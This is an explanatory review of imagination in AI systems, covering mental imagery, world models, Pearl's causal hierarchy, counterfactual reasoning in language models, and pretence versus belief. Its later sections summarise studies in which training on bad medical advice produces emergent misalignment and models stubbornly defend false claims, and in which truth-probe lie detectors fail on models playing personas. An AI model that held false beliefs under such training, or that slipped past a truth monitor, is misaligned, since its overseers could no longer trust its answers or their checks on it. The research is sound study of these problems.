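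Zenon Pylyshyn objected that these times might reflect what people know about seeing and moving. Someone asked to imagine crossing an island knows that longer journeys take longer, and may reproduce the delay. On his account, a description could produce the same results. Kosslyn pointed to evidence that imagery activates parts of the visual cortex laid out like a map of the visual field, and that magnetic stimulation of this region impairs performance on an imagery task. Pylyshyn replied that activity in a map-like region does not show that the brain uses its spatial layout to form images.

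Researchers can inspect how a machine stores a scene, which helps settle whether its imagery is depictive. A generated frame is depictive because neighbouring pixels stand for neighbouring parts of the scene. The latent state in Ha and Schmidhuber's racing model is a list of 32 numbers, with no part set aside for the left of the track, yet a decoder can turn it into a picture. So a format isn't depictive just because a picture can be decoded from it, since an artist can also draw a picture from a written description.

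Pylyshyn's reply still applies to machines, because a network might store a scene as a grid without using the layout. Researchers could test whether it uses the layout by moving a patch of activations to a neighbouring position and checking whether the robot reaches for the key in the corresponding place. Reaction times would be less informative than in people, because one pass through a typical network takes the same time whether an object has to turn 10 degrees or 170. The number of steps in a rollout might vary with the angle, though.

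### Language models on imagery tasks

Some tasks seemed to require mental pictures. Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah (1989) asked people to combine simple shapes in their minds and say what the result looked like. One example was to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and put a capital J underneath. Many people report an umbrella, although they aren't told to imagine one.

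In *Artificial Phantasia*, Morgan McCarty and Jorge Morales (2025) gave language models and 100 people the same written instructions of this kind, including dozens of new items that could not have been in the models' training data. The best models scored significantly above the human average, and models did better when they could reason at greater length in text before answering. McCarty and Morales conclude that reasoning without pictures may be enough for a task that psychologists had thought required them.

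This supports Pylyshyn on one point, since success at such a task does not prove that the solver used a depictive format. It doesn't show which format people use, because two systems can solve the same problem differently. People with aphantasia, who report no visual imagery, also tend to solve mental rotation problems about as accurately as others. The result also doesn't show that the models' internal states are purely descriptive. Othello-GPT received only lists of moves and still developed a map of the board, and several leading language models have trained on images as well as text.

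Other experiments give models something closer to imagery and measure whether it helps. In *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025), Chengzu Li and colleagues trained a model to draw the situation after each step of a spatial problem, such as finding a route through a grid. Drawing was competitive with reasoning in words overall, and more reliable in the hardest settings, where reasoning in words failed. In *Machine Mental Imagery* (2025), Zeyuan Yang and colleagues had a model insert latent states, rather than finished pictures, into its text. Training first matched these states to embeddings of helpful images, then let them change however improved the answers. The model reasoned better with them, but after the second stage they may no longer depict anything.

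In *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, Jialong Wu and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning in words with reasoning that uses generated images. Generating images helped on tasks such as paper folding, which are awkward to describe in words, but gave no clear advantage on simple mazes, where a few coordinates are enough. Similarly, a robot needs only a sentence to remember which drawer holds a key, but an image may save it a lot of calculation when it has to work out whether its gripper will fit between the key and the drawer's edge.

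### Telling imagery from perception

A system that uses the same states for perceiving and imagining can confuse the two, as people sometimes do. Cheves Perky (1910) asked people to imagine objects, such as a banana, on a screen while she secretly projected a very faint image of the object onto it. Most thought they were imagining the projected image.

Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming (2023) found that when people imagined a striped pattern while looking for a faint one in visual noise, they became more likely to report that the pattern was there. This suggests that the brain adds imagined and perceived signals together and judges the total to be real if it is strong enough. Using brain imaging, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) found that activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region involved in vision, predicted these judgements whether the signal came from the screen or from imagination. Imagery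 is usually weaker than perception, so judging by strength normally works, but people can mistake a faint sight for imagination or a vivid image for something real.

Most learned simulators need no way to distinguish perceived states from imagined ones, because their programmers keep track of the source. In Oh's scheme, the program calls either the encoder or the dynamics model to produce a latent state, so the source is known. But the states themselves need not carry a label, and the policy may receive both kinds through the same input. In the experiments on dreaming, predicted frames replaced true ones in the agent's stored history. If the robot saved its image of the open drawer in the same way and lost the record of its source, the image would accidentally become a belief, and the robot might later reach into a closed drawer.

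Prediction error can partly help a system distinguish what it imagines from what it perceives. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that when their dynamics model predicts badly, the agent has probably reached an unfamiliar part of the world, and Maes and colleagues found that their model's surprise reliably detects physically implausible events. But prediction error shows whether an event is unlikely, not whether it is imagined. It would be high if the robot saw a real drawer fly across the room, and low if the robot imagined something plausible.

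Google DeepMind puts an invisible watermark in everything Genie 4 generates, so software can tell its output from camera footage. The watermark identifies the source more reliably than signal strength does, but it is meant to inform people. A robot would benefit only if its perception system checked for the watermark.

Language models show some signs of checking whether a representation came from their input, although nobody built in such a check. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the activations for a concept into a model while it read an unrelated sentence. Some of Anthropic's Claude models could name the concept as something they were thinking about and still repeat the sentence correctly, so they distinguished the concept from the text. They did this unreliably, and the inserted concepts were not images, but the task, like Perky's,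 requires separating what came from outside from what did not.

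## Hypotheticals: working out what would be the case

The robot's hypothetical about the key in the coat can take three forms, each of which needs a different calculation. The robot might suppose that it learns the key is there, and conclude that someone probably wore the coat today. It might suppose that it puts the key there itself, in which case it could conclude nothing about who wore the coat. Or it might already have found the key in the drawer, and ask how long the search would have taken if the key had been in the coat.

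### One light, three answers

Suppose a timer is meant to turn on the hall light every evening but works only half the time. The robot can tell when the timer has failed, and it presses the light switch exactly then. Pressing the switch always works, so the light comes on every evening. What happens to the light if the robot doesn't press the switch?

If we see that the robot isn't pressing, we can infer that the timer worked, so the light is certainly on. If someone locks the robot in the kitchen so that it can't press, we can't infer anything about the timer from the fact that it isn't pressing, so the chance that the light is on is one half. If the robot did press this evening, the timer must have failed, so the light would be off if the robot had not pressed.

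We can calculate all three answers from one structural causal model. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, such a model has background variables with probabilities, observed variables, and a rule that sets each observed variable. Let T be 1 if the timer works, R be 1 if the robot presses, and L be 1 if the light is on:

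- T is 1 with probability ½
- R ← 1 − T
- L ← 1 if T = 1 or R = 1, and otherwise 0

The arrows show that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, not the reverse. When we observe that R = 0, we keep every rule and ignore the evenings when R = 1. When someone intervenes to set R to 0, we replace the rule for R with R ← 0 and leave the other rules alone. The usual notation for this intervention is do(R = 0).

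A counterfactual takes three steps, which *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the background facts from what happened. The robot pressed, so T = 0.
2. Change one rule. Replace the rule for R with R ← 0.
3. Recompute the result. Both T and R are 0, so L = 0.

An intervention skips the first step, so the timer keeps its original chance of working. In a counterfactual, the timer is in the same state on the imagined evening as it was on the actual one.

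### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these questions in a hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactuals, which correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining. In an example from *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a shop's sales records show whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. They don't show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because customers might then behave differently.

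The same facts can look very different at different levels. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Doctors usually prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom happen to be resistant.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How many treated patients survive? | 74% |
| Association | How many untreated patients survive? | 32% |
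| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone took the drug? | 25% |
| Intervention | How many would survive if nobody took it? | 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of the untreated patients who died, how many would the drug have saved? | 2% |
| Counterfactual | Of the untreated patients who survived, how many would have died with the drug? | 89% |

The drug looks helpful in the hospital's records, but giving it to everyone would do great harm. The counterfactuals show that the doctors were right to withhold it from most of the patients who didn't get it.

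We can't determine from observation alone what an intervention would do. Suppose we can see the robot and the light but not the timer. We would see the robot press the switch on half the evenings and the light on every evening. We would see the same thing if the light were wired to stay on and the robot pressed a disconnected switch at random. But if we locked the robot in the kitchen, the light would be on half the evenings with the timer and every evening with the permanent wiring.

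Experiments don't usually settle counterfactuals either. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a trial in which a treatment makes no difference to the survival rate, and ask whether a patient who took it and died would have lived without it. The treatment may have no effect on anyone, in which case the patient would have died anyway. But if the survival rate is 50% with or without the treatment, it could also save half the patients and kill the other half, in which case this patient would have lived without it.

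The timer is an exception, because observation and experiment together give the answer. Without any presses, the light would come on half the time. The evenings when the robot chooses not to press already account for that half, so on all the others the light would have stayed off without a press. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that if we picked a causal model at random, using any smooth distribution, there would be zero probability of such an exception, where a lower level settles everything at a higher one.

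Causal inference is still possible under this result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Someone who already knows part of the causal structure, such as which variables can affect which, can often calculate the effects of an intervention from observations. But their knowledge of the structure has to come from somewhere other than those observations.

### What a world-model needs at each level

A world-model needs only the probabilities of things occurring together to reason about association. To reason about intervention, it also needs to represent what would change, and what would stay the same, if something outside the usual pattern set one of the variables. To reason about counterfactuals, it needs rules that link outcomes to background facts, and a way to keep the facts it has inferred while it changes something else.

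Whether a simulator that predicts the next state from an action reaches the second level depends on its training data. If engineers trained one on recordings of the robot's evenings that included no information about the timer, it would predict that the light comes on whether or not the robot presses. A robot that planned with this simulator would decide that it never needed to press. The engineers could avoid this by having the robot press at random during some of the recordings, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing agent steered at random.

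Counterfactual reasoning, which Oh lists among the uses of explicit world-models, is harder for these simulators because an ordinary rollout makes fresh random draws. If the robot ran a rollout for an evening on which it didn't press, the simulated timer would work half the time. This answers the question about intervention. To work out what would have happened on the actual evening, the robot would have to infer that the timer failed and keep that failure fixed in the rollout.

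A model needs accurate probabilities as well as the right causal structure. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that if a model has the wrong probabilities for what it observes, nothing guarantees that its answers at the higher levels are correct. A robot might understand the wiring perfectly but wrongly think that the timer works 90% of the time. It would then be far too confident that the light would come on without the robot's action.

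### What a system can learn from text

Pearl argues in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that purely observational information can't answer questions about interventions. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) similarly argues that language models learn only from factual data, so they can approximate what happened but not what would have happened otherwise.

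However, text contains more than observations. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) notes that scientific writing is full of claims about interventions, such as that holding one variable fixed removes a spurious correlation between two others. Similarly, the robot's owner might write, "I locked the robot in the kitchen all week, and the hall was dark on four evenings." A language model only observes this sentence, but the sentence reports an experiment. People also write counterfactuals, such as "If the robot hadn't pressed the switch, I would have tripped." The Causal Hierarchy Theorem limits what anyone can infer from observations of the hall, but it doesn't rule out learning from reports by people who have experimented there.

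One objection is that a model might merely repeat such reports. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system can learn something more general from records of other people's experiments. They built small worlds with five variables, A to E, and changed the causal links between the variables from episode to episode. An expert program altered each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to maximize one chosen variable. The agent learned only by imitating recordings of the expert.

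In all the training recordings, D had no effect on E. The researchers then put the agent in worlds where D was the strongest influence on E. The agent experimented, discovered the link and used it to earn close to the best possible rewards. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched simpler strategies based on correlations. So it had learned how to find out which variables affect which, rather than just memorising the links. It still had to do its own experiments in the new worlds, as watching them wasn't enough.

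A system with data from experiments might also fail to use it. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small transformers to predict the effects of interventions in artificial worlds. In the test worlds, X and Y tended to move in opposite directions, although raising X raised Y. Networks that received only observations of a world got the direction of the effect right in 7 of 50 worlds and backwards in 29. Networks that received a mixture of observations and experimental results got it right in 18 and backwards in 19. Those that received only experimental results got it right in 41 and backwards in 4, and even a perfect method would make about that many errors because the results were noisy.

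The mixed network had learned to use experiments, but the observations interfered. When Xun deleted the observations from the input, without retraining the network, it got the direction right in 7 of the 9 worlds tested. Doubling the number of experimental results while keeping the observations didn't solve the problem. These networks had only about 25 million weights, but reversals were still much more common with mixed evidence in a version with 930 million.

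### Sorting the possible from the impossible

A system may need some idea of whether a supposition could be true before it works out what would follow. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looks for this inside language models. It uses four categories, illustrated with ways of chilling a drink. Chilling it with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with "yesterday" inconceivable, because that sentence makes no sense.

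For each pair of categories, they matched sentences from one category with sentences from the other that differed in little else, and recorded the model's activations at the final full stop. They subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's, then averaged the differences over many sentence pairs to get a direction in activation space. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which one's activations lay further along that direction.

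They built the directions from one set of sentences and tested them on three others. Some tests were designed so that word associations alone wouldn't identify the sensible sentence. For example, "The laptop bought the teacher" contains the same words as "The teacher bought the laptop". Another test compared research funded by a traveller with research funded by a microscope, which is nonsensical even though research and microscopes are more closely related. In models with at least 2 billion weights, the directions did at least as well as the usual method of comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences.

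Smaller models did worse, and their sentence probabilities distinguished probable from inconceivable sentences better than their directions did. However, four of the six smaller models were versions of GPT-2, which is much older than the rest, so size may not fully explain the change at 2 billion parameters.

Lepori and colleagues found that the distinctions emerged in a consistent order as models got larger, as training went on, and from earlier to later layers. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible events, then probable from improbable ones, and finally improbable from impossible ones. Young children also struggle to tell improbable events from impossible ones.

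The directions also reflected people's uncertainty. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict, from a sentence's position along three of the directions, how many people would call an event possible. These are its predictions for one set of events, using a model with 9 billion weights:

| Someone is about to stay awake for | People who said it was possible | Prediction from the directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
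|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

There is some evidence that the directions affect what models write. When the researchers added the "inconceivable" direction to one model's activations, it completed "Someone fixed the car with a" with "smile" instead of "hammer". But they call this evidence preliminary, and many of the altered continuations were not in the intended category.

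A model can sort events in this way without being able to reason from a supposition. It might correctly mark chilling a drink with fire as impossible, yet be unable to work out what else would be different if fire made things cold. The categories also don't show whether the model believes something or is only supposing it. For example, the key being in the coat is a probable event whether the robot believes it, supposes it or has just ruled it out.

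### Premises that contradict stored facts

To say where the Eiffel Tower would be if Paris were in Italy, a language model has to set aside its knowledge that Paris is in France but still use its knowledge that the tower is in Paris. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this ability in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. They gave the models a premise about causes, then asked a yes-or-no question. When the premise agreed with what the models already knew, the models answered correctly at least 90% of the time. When it contradicted their knowledge, such as a premise that heavy rain makes deserts expand, accuracy fell to around 50%, no better than guessing.

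Some of these errors may have been misunderstandings. One version of the instructions invited the models to "extrapolate beyond the given context", so a model could reasonably have answered about actual rain. But *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) found a similar problem with clearer instructions to reason only from the premises and ignore whether they were true. The models averaged 58% on problems that conflicted with their knowledge and 72% on problems that agreed with it.

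Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found a mechanism that could explain part of this. They asked models whether conclusions followed from premises, whatever the truth of either. For example, if all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, it follows that some dogs are cats. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Argument | Correct without written reasoning | Correct with written reasoning |
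|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98% | 100% |

The model often labelled arguments valid when their conclusions were true and invalid when they were false. In its activations, the direction that separated "valid" from "invalid" was similar to the truth direction. In the two main models tested, the similarity ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Unrelated directions scored much lower. Adding the truth direction to a model's activations could change whether it judged an argument valid, and adding the validity direction could change whether it judged a statement true.

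Models whose two directions were more alike tended to make more of these errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues reduced the errors by adding a vector that represented the difference between the two tasks. They suggest that models confuse truth with validity because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises. Written reasoning greatly reduced the errors but left the two directions just as similar, so it must help in some other way.

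In other experiments, models readily follow a false premise over what they have learned. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) planted false facts in passages of text and then asked models about them. Models that use attention, the mechanism by which transformers draw on earlier parts of their input, repeated the falsehood at least 93.5% of the time in 31-line passages, even when they had learned the true fact. Models from the Mamba family, which don't use attention, did so less often. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) found a vector that could switch small models between copying a false statement from the text and recalling the true one. Making them recall took much stronger edits than making them copy, and those edits also disrupted their other predictions.

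These results are compatible with those on reasoning, because the tasks are different. A model can answer a question about a planted fact by copying a word from the passage. It can't copy the answer about the Eiffel Tower, so it has to combine the premise with something it already knows. Copying also doesn't show that a model is supposing anything, since it may have believed the passage.

Yamin and colleagues studied the difficulty in small transformers to avoid the effects of commercial training, which often rewards factual answers. They trained the transformers on an artificial network of facts, then on questions with counterfactual premises. The transformers soon learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned, but never learned to ignore irrelevant premises. This is like answering "Canada" when asked where the Eiffel Tower would be if New York were in Canada. When the researchers included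 counterfactual questions from the start of training, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question. The transformers learned faster if a special symbol marked these questions as counterfactual. So transformers can learn to apply a supposition selectively, and it helps if the input distinguishes suppositions from facts.

In more recent models the problem is smaller but still measurable. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with invented ones, kept the structure the same, and asked nine models the same questions about both versions. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, every model scored lower on the invented version, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Across all questions, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell only from 95.7% to 92.3%. The researchers varied reasoning effort in one model,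 and more effort did not close the gap.

Surprisingly, only 1% to 3% of the models' wrong answers to the reasoning questions repeated the fact from the real article, so stored knowledge must usually affect their reasoning in less direct ways. Tighidet and colleagues also found that accuracy was lowest when they replaced about half the details, and partly recovered when they replaced them all. A wholly invented article is unfamiliar but doesn't contradict the model's stored knowledge, whereas a half-changed article contains false claims about familiar people and places. Most hypotheticals are more like the half-changed article, because they alter one thing and keep the rest.

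## Pretence, fiction and role-play: content that is used but not believed

Suppose a child in the flat tells the robot to pretend that the coat in the hall is a sleeping dragon with the key in its pocket. The robot creeps up to the coat and slowly reaches in. It still believes that the key is in the drawer, and if the owner interrupts the game to leave for work, it goes to the drawer. Pretence is speaking or acting as if a content were true without believing it. The robot could suppose that the key was in the coat without moving, but in pretence it acts on the content, so someone who saw only the game might mistake the pretence for a belief.

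### How people keep pretence apart from belief

The philosophers Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, describe the mind as a set of "boxes", each of which stands for a causal role, not a place in the brain. Someone who believes a cup is empty has a representation with that content in their Belief Box, where it can combine with desires to produce action. Pretended contents go into a Possible World Box, a temporary workspace for working out how things would be under some assumption. Nichols and Stich suspect that people also use it for hypothetical reasoning.

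An experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie illustrates how much the two boxes have in common. Two-year-olds pretended to fill two toy cups with tea. Leslie turned one cup upside down, shook it and put it back, then asked which cup was empty. Both were empty, but the children pointed to the one he had turned over. They applied what they knew about real tea to pretend tea. Nichols and Stich propose that this happens because pretended and believed contents are in the same "code", so the same inference processes can work on both.

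On their account, an episode of pretence works as follows:

1. The pretender puts a premise in the Possible World Box, such as "We are having a tea party."
2. The pretender's beliefs go in too, except those that conflict with the premise. The process that filters them is the one that normally revises beliefs in the light of news. Nichols and Stich admit that nobody knows how it works.
3. The pretender infers what follows, and makes up details that the premise leaves open, such as what to order in a pretend restaurant.
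4. The pretender forms a belief about the result, for example that if this were a tea party, the overturned cup would be empty. This belief combines with a real desire to behave roughly as one would at a tea party.

Because of the last step, pretended contents affect action only indirectly. Nichols and Stich asked students to pretend they were home alone and heard a noise in the basement. One student dialled 911 but made sure the call would not go through. If she had added "there is a burglar" to her beliefs, she would have had good reason to let it go through.

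Philosophers dispute several parts of this account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) explains. Some argue that imagination guides pretend play directly, without a belief about what would be the case. Peter Langland-Hassan denies that imagining is a separate attitude. On his view, someone who imagines that Harry Potter studies at Hogwarts may just believe something about a fictional character. Susanna Schellenberg argues that an actor deeply immersed in a role can be in a state between imagining and believing. Shen-yi Liao and Tyler Doggett reply that borderline cases are a poor reason to merge two useful categories.

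The separation can also fail. In *On the relation between pretense and belief*, Tamar Gendler describes how children "quarantine" pretence, so they do not expect spilled pretend tea to wet the table. She calls it "contagion" when imagined content influences real behaviour, as when someone imagines a monster in a closet and then hesitates to open the door.

### What could do the separating in a network

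The account can apply to a neural network even though a network has no visible compartments, because the boxes are only causal roles. But something must make the robot's network process "the key is in the coat" differently when the child is playing than when the owner is late for work. Each content might carry a tag, such as "pretend" or "real", or the network might store both kinds of content in the same way and select between them when it produces an answer.

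Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found evidence for the second arrangement in a related task. They gave language models short texts in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red, and had the models complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the actual cup. They then copied small parts of a model's activations on one text into its activations on another, to see which parts controlled the answer.

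They found two such parts. The first held the colour. A copying procedure developed on questions about Anna's belief had 89% to 95% as much effect on questions about the real cup, so this part apparently did not mark the colour as believed or real. The second part, located where the model is about to answer, determined whether the model would report Anna's colour or the real one. Copying it could switch the answer from Anna's colour to the real one without bringing in a colour from the other text. These results held in models from three families.

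This resembles Nichols and Stich's shared code, because the two contents have the same format and differ in how the network uses them. However, the test texts were short and simple, and Anna was a character the model read about. A model that plays Anna has to answer as her, perhaps through a long conversation, and might handle this differently.

### Truth readings that invert during a conversation

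In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a truth direction when a model plays a role. Most of their experiments used Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave it yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and supplied each answer in turn as if the model had given it. They recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" and trained a linear probe on them to distinguish factual from non-factual answers.

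They summarised the probe's scores as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a<sup>+</sup>) − φ(q, a<sup>−</sup>)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q, a<sup>+</sup> is the factual answer and a<sup>−</sup> is the other one. A positive margin means the probe tends to score factual answers higher, and a negative margin means it tends to score them lower.

In their first test, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. The margin for basic science questions became negative. The model's beliefs about physics had presumably not changed, so the probe may have detected which answer was appropriate to give rather than which one the model believed. To control for this, the researchers trained new probes on ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions together, so that each probe's direction had to work for both.

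They then replayed two written conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same in both, but the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

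| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after consciousness conversation | Correct after chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| The model's consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The correct answers to questions about a model's consciousness are debatable. The researchers included the chakras conversation partly because its questions should be less ambiguous. The readings also inverted when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation.

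Stories had much less effect. When Gemma's side of the conversation included a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, readings on that topic hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had a somewhat larger effect, but still much less than the conversations did. So the effect of false claims seems to depend on whether the model has made them as a participant or as the teller of an explicit fiction.

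Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play rather than a fundamental change in the model's knowledge or beliefs. Their best evidence is a conversation in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The readings switched back and forth as Gemma took each side. In another test, they ended the chakras conversation with an added exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers. This moved the readings a long way back towards the facts, but the margin did not become positive again.

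The researchers took their readings after supplying an answer, so they could not test directly whether the represented "factuality" had caused it. In a separate experiment, they edited Gemma's activations just before it answered. An edit that normally made Gemma more likely to say "yes" made it less likely to do so after the chakras conversation, but not after the consciousness conversation. An engineer who found a truth direction while the robot was fetching keys therefore could not assume that editing along it would have the same effect while the robot was hunting dragons.

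### Historical personas and three measures of belief

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used roles whose beliefs differ from modern knowledge in a predictable way. Their 15 main personas included Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a typical Athenian chronicler. For each, they collected false statements the persona would have believed. Darwin, for example, likely believed that light travels through an invisible "aether". They compared these with false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Both kinds are false, so a difference in results between them should reflect the role.

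The models received the personas in four ways. Two used only text in the conversation, either a detailed description of the character or up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life. The third was ordinary persona training on 300 answers in character. The fourth, Open Character Training, trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's outlook, then trains it on reflections in which it describes itself as the character.

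The comparison was with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples changes its behaviour much more widely. The main cases were models trained on bad medical advice without being given a character to play.

The researchers used three measures. The first was how far a truth probe's scores for false statements moved towards "true", on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. For the other two, they adapted the tests that Slocum and colleagues used on implanted facts. They checked whether the model stood by a false claim it had just made when challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and whether it reasoned from the claim in answering a further question. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

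| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona training | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shifts are only roughly comparable. The figure for Open Character Training is relative to falsehoods the persona would have rejected, and it rises to 0.20 at a later layer. The figure for emergent misalignment covers false claims about historical atrocities, whose scores changed the most, while scores for simple factual errors hardly changed.

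Ordinary persona training produced convincing characters. The models identified themselves as the persona 98% of the time, but they usually gave up its false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character, as if Darwin were reconsidering the aether. They could defend a claim, since they were much firmer about true statements that the persona would also have accepted, and stood by 65% of them.

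The roles still affected the probe's scores. When the researchers only described a persona in the prompt, scores fell for every kind of statement, but they fell about half as much for falsehoods the persona believed (0.91, in the probe's original units) as for those it would have rejected (1.88). Part of this effect may come from historical context in general, since biographical details about other personas produced a smaller version of it in Llama.

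A second probe could identify with 95% accuracy which falsehoods a persona would endorse. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. This is roughly what we would expect if a network separated pretence from belief without compartments. Such a network could represent both that Darwin would accept the aether and that there is no aether, and use the first fact to choose its words.

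After Open Character Training, Llama defended the persona's false beliefs and also denied modern facts that the persona could not have accepted. It denied these facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before training. The effects were weaker in a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, which defended 42% of the persona's false beliefs.

Emergent misalignment also changed the truth direction. In Llama, the similarity between the directions before and after training was 0.58, compared with 0.97 after ordinary persona training. Using the original probe and scale for both models gave an even larger shift, so retraining the probe did not create the effect. The amount of training did not explain the effect either. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a character on the same number of examples, and it stood by its false claims 3% of the time, compared with 46% for the misaligned model.

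The behavioural results for emergent misalignment are harder to interpret. The misaligned models defended false claims in every category tested, including simple factual errors whose probe scores had barely changed. This suggests that they had become more stubborn in general, but stubbornness can't be the whole explanation, because Llama stood by only 35% of its true statements, a smaller share than of its false ones.

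### Familiar fiction and invented facts

Explicit stories barely changed Gemma's truth readings, but both stories were new. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared well-known fiction with content that models are unlikely to have seen before. A familiar example was that Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean. An unfamiliar one was that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates, two places the researchers made up.

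They placed 100 such statements before a true one and asked 21 models whether the last statement was true, false or neither. They then counted how many true statements a model had accepted without this context but no longer accepted with it. These are the median rates:

| Statements placed first | True statements about cities | True definitions of words |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, limited to those true in their story | 17% | 29% |
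| Invented, with spelling patterns like real statements | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with spelling patterns like fictional ones | 53% | 67% |

A model may be better at setting aside fiction that it recognises. If a claim mentions Bikini Bottom, the model has information about which story the claim comes from. It has no such information about Norminsk, and may become less likely to call any statement true.

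Dies and colleagues also found much smaller changes with probes. In every subject, fewer than 8% of the statements that the probes had classified as true lost that classification. The researchers had retrained the probes with fictional or invented statements labelled as true, then checked whether they still classified real truths correctly. This shows that the boundary around true statements is fairly stable when the probes are retrained to include fiction. It doesn't show what happens to a model's activations after it reads 100 claims about places that don't exist, so it can't establish that this context changed the models' answers but not their beliefs.

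### Why the two role-play studies seem to conflict

Lampinen and colleagues found that a role can turn truth readings upside down, while Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting and ordinary persona training barely move them. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the role | A conversation | A description, examples or training |
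| Where the probe reads | "Yes" or "No" in the model's own answer | The end of a statement in the user's message |
| Subject | The topic of the conversation, sometimes the model itself | Beliefs from the persona's time |
| What the probe learned from | Answers to questions, including on opposite day | Plain true and false statements |

Where the reading is taken could easily matter. The robot is continuing the role when it processes its own words in the dragon game, but it may be assessing someone else's claim when it processes a statement from the child. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results did not change significantly when rescored with the method of Slocum and colleagues, which puts the statement in the model's own turn. This is evidence against position being the full explanation. But the analysis they cite in support compares original and retrained probes, and does not give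 separate results for the two positions. A bare statement in the model's turn also differs from an answer to a question.

A third study, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that probe readings taken on a model's own answers can be wrong even without a long conversation. The researchers gave three models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, short prompts such as "You are a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer." They collected the false answers each model gave in character and the correct answers it gave as an ordinary assistant, then placed both after the persona's prompt. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to separate the correct answers from the false ones.

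The choice of questions explains less. "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences) is ambiguous in a role, because "you" could refer to the character, and if the character is a conscious machine, the right answer is "yes". But the probes in the study by von Klinski and colleagues also failed on questions about impersonal facts, such as whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Lampinen and colleagues asked about topics central to the role, but that doesn't help explain the results either, because Sturgeon and colleagues also chose statements that the persona would have endorsed.

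The number of turns doesn't seem to be decisive either. In the argument about consciousness, readings could change from one message to the next, but 32 questions and answers about a historical figure's life did not move false beliefs into the true range. Those answers gave biographical details and did not assert the beliefs the researchers tested, whereas in the chakras conversation the model had already made claims about the topic in question. What a model has already said in its role may therefore matter more than how long it has played that role.

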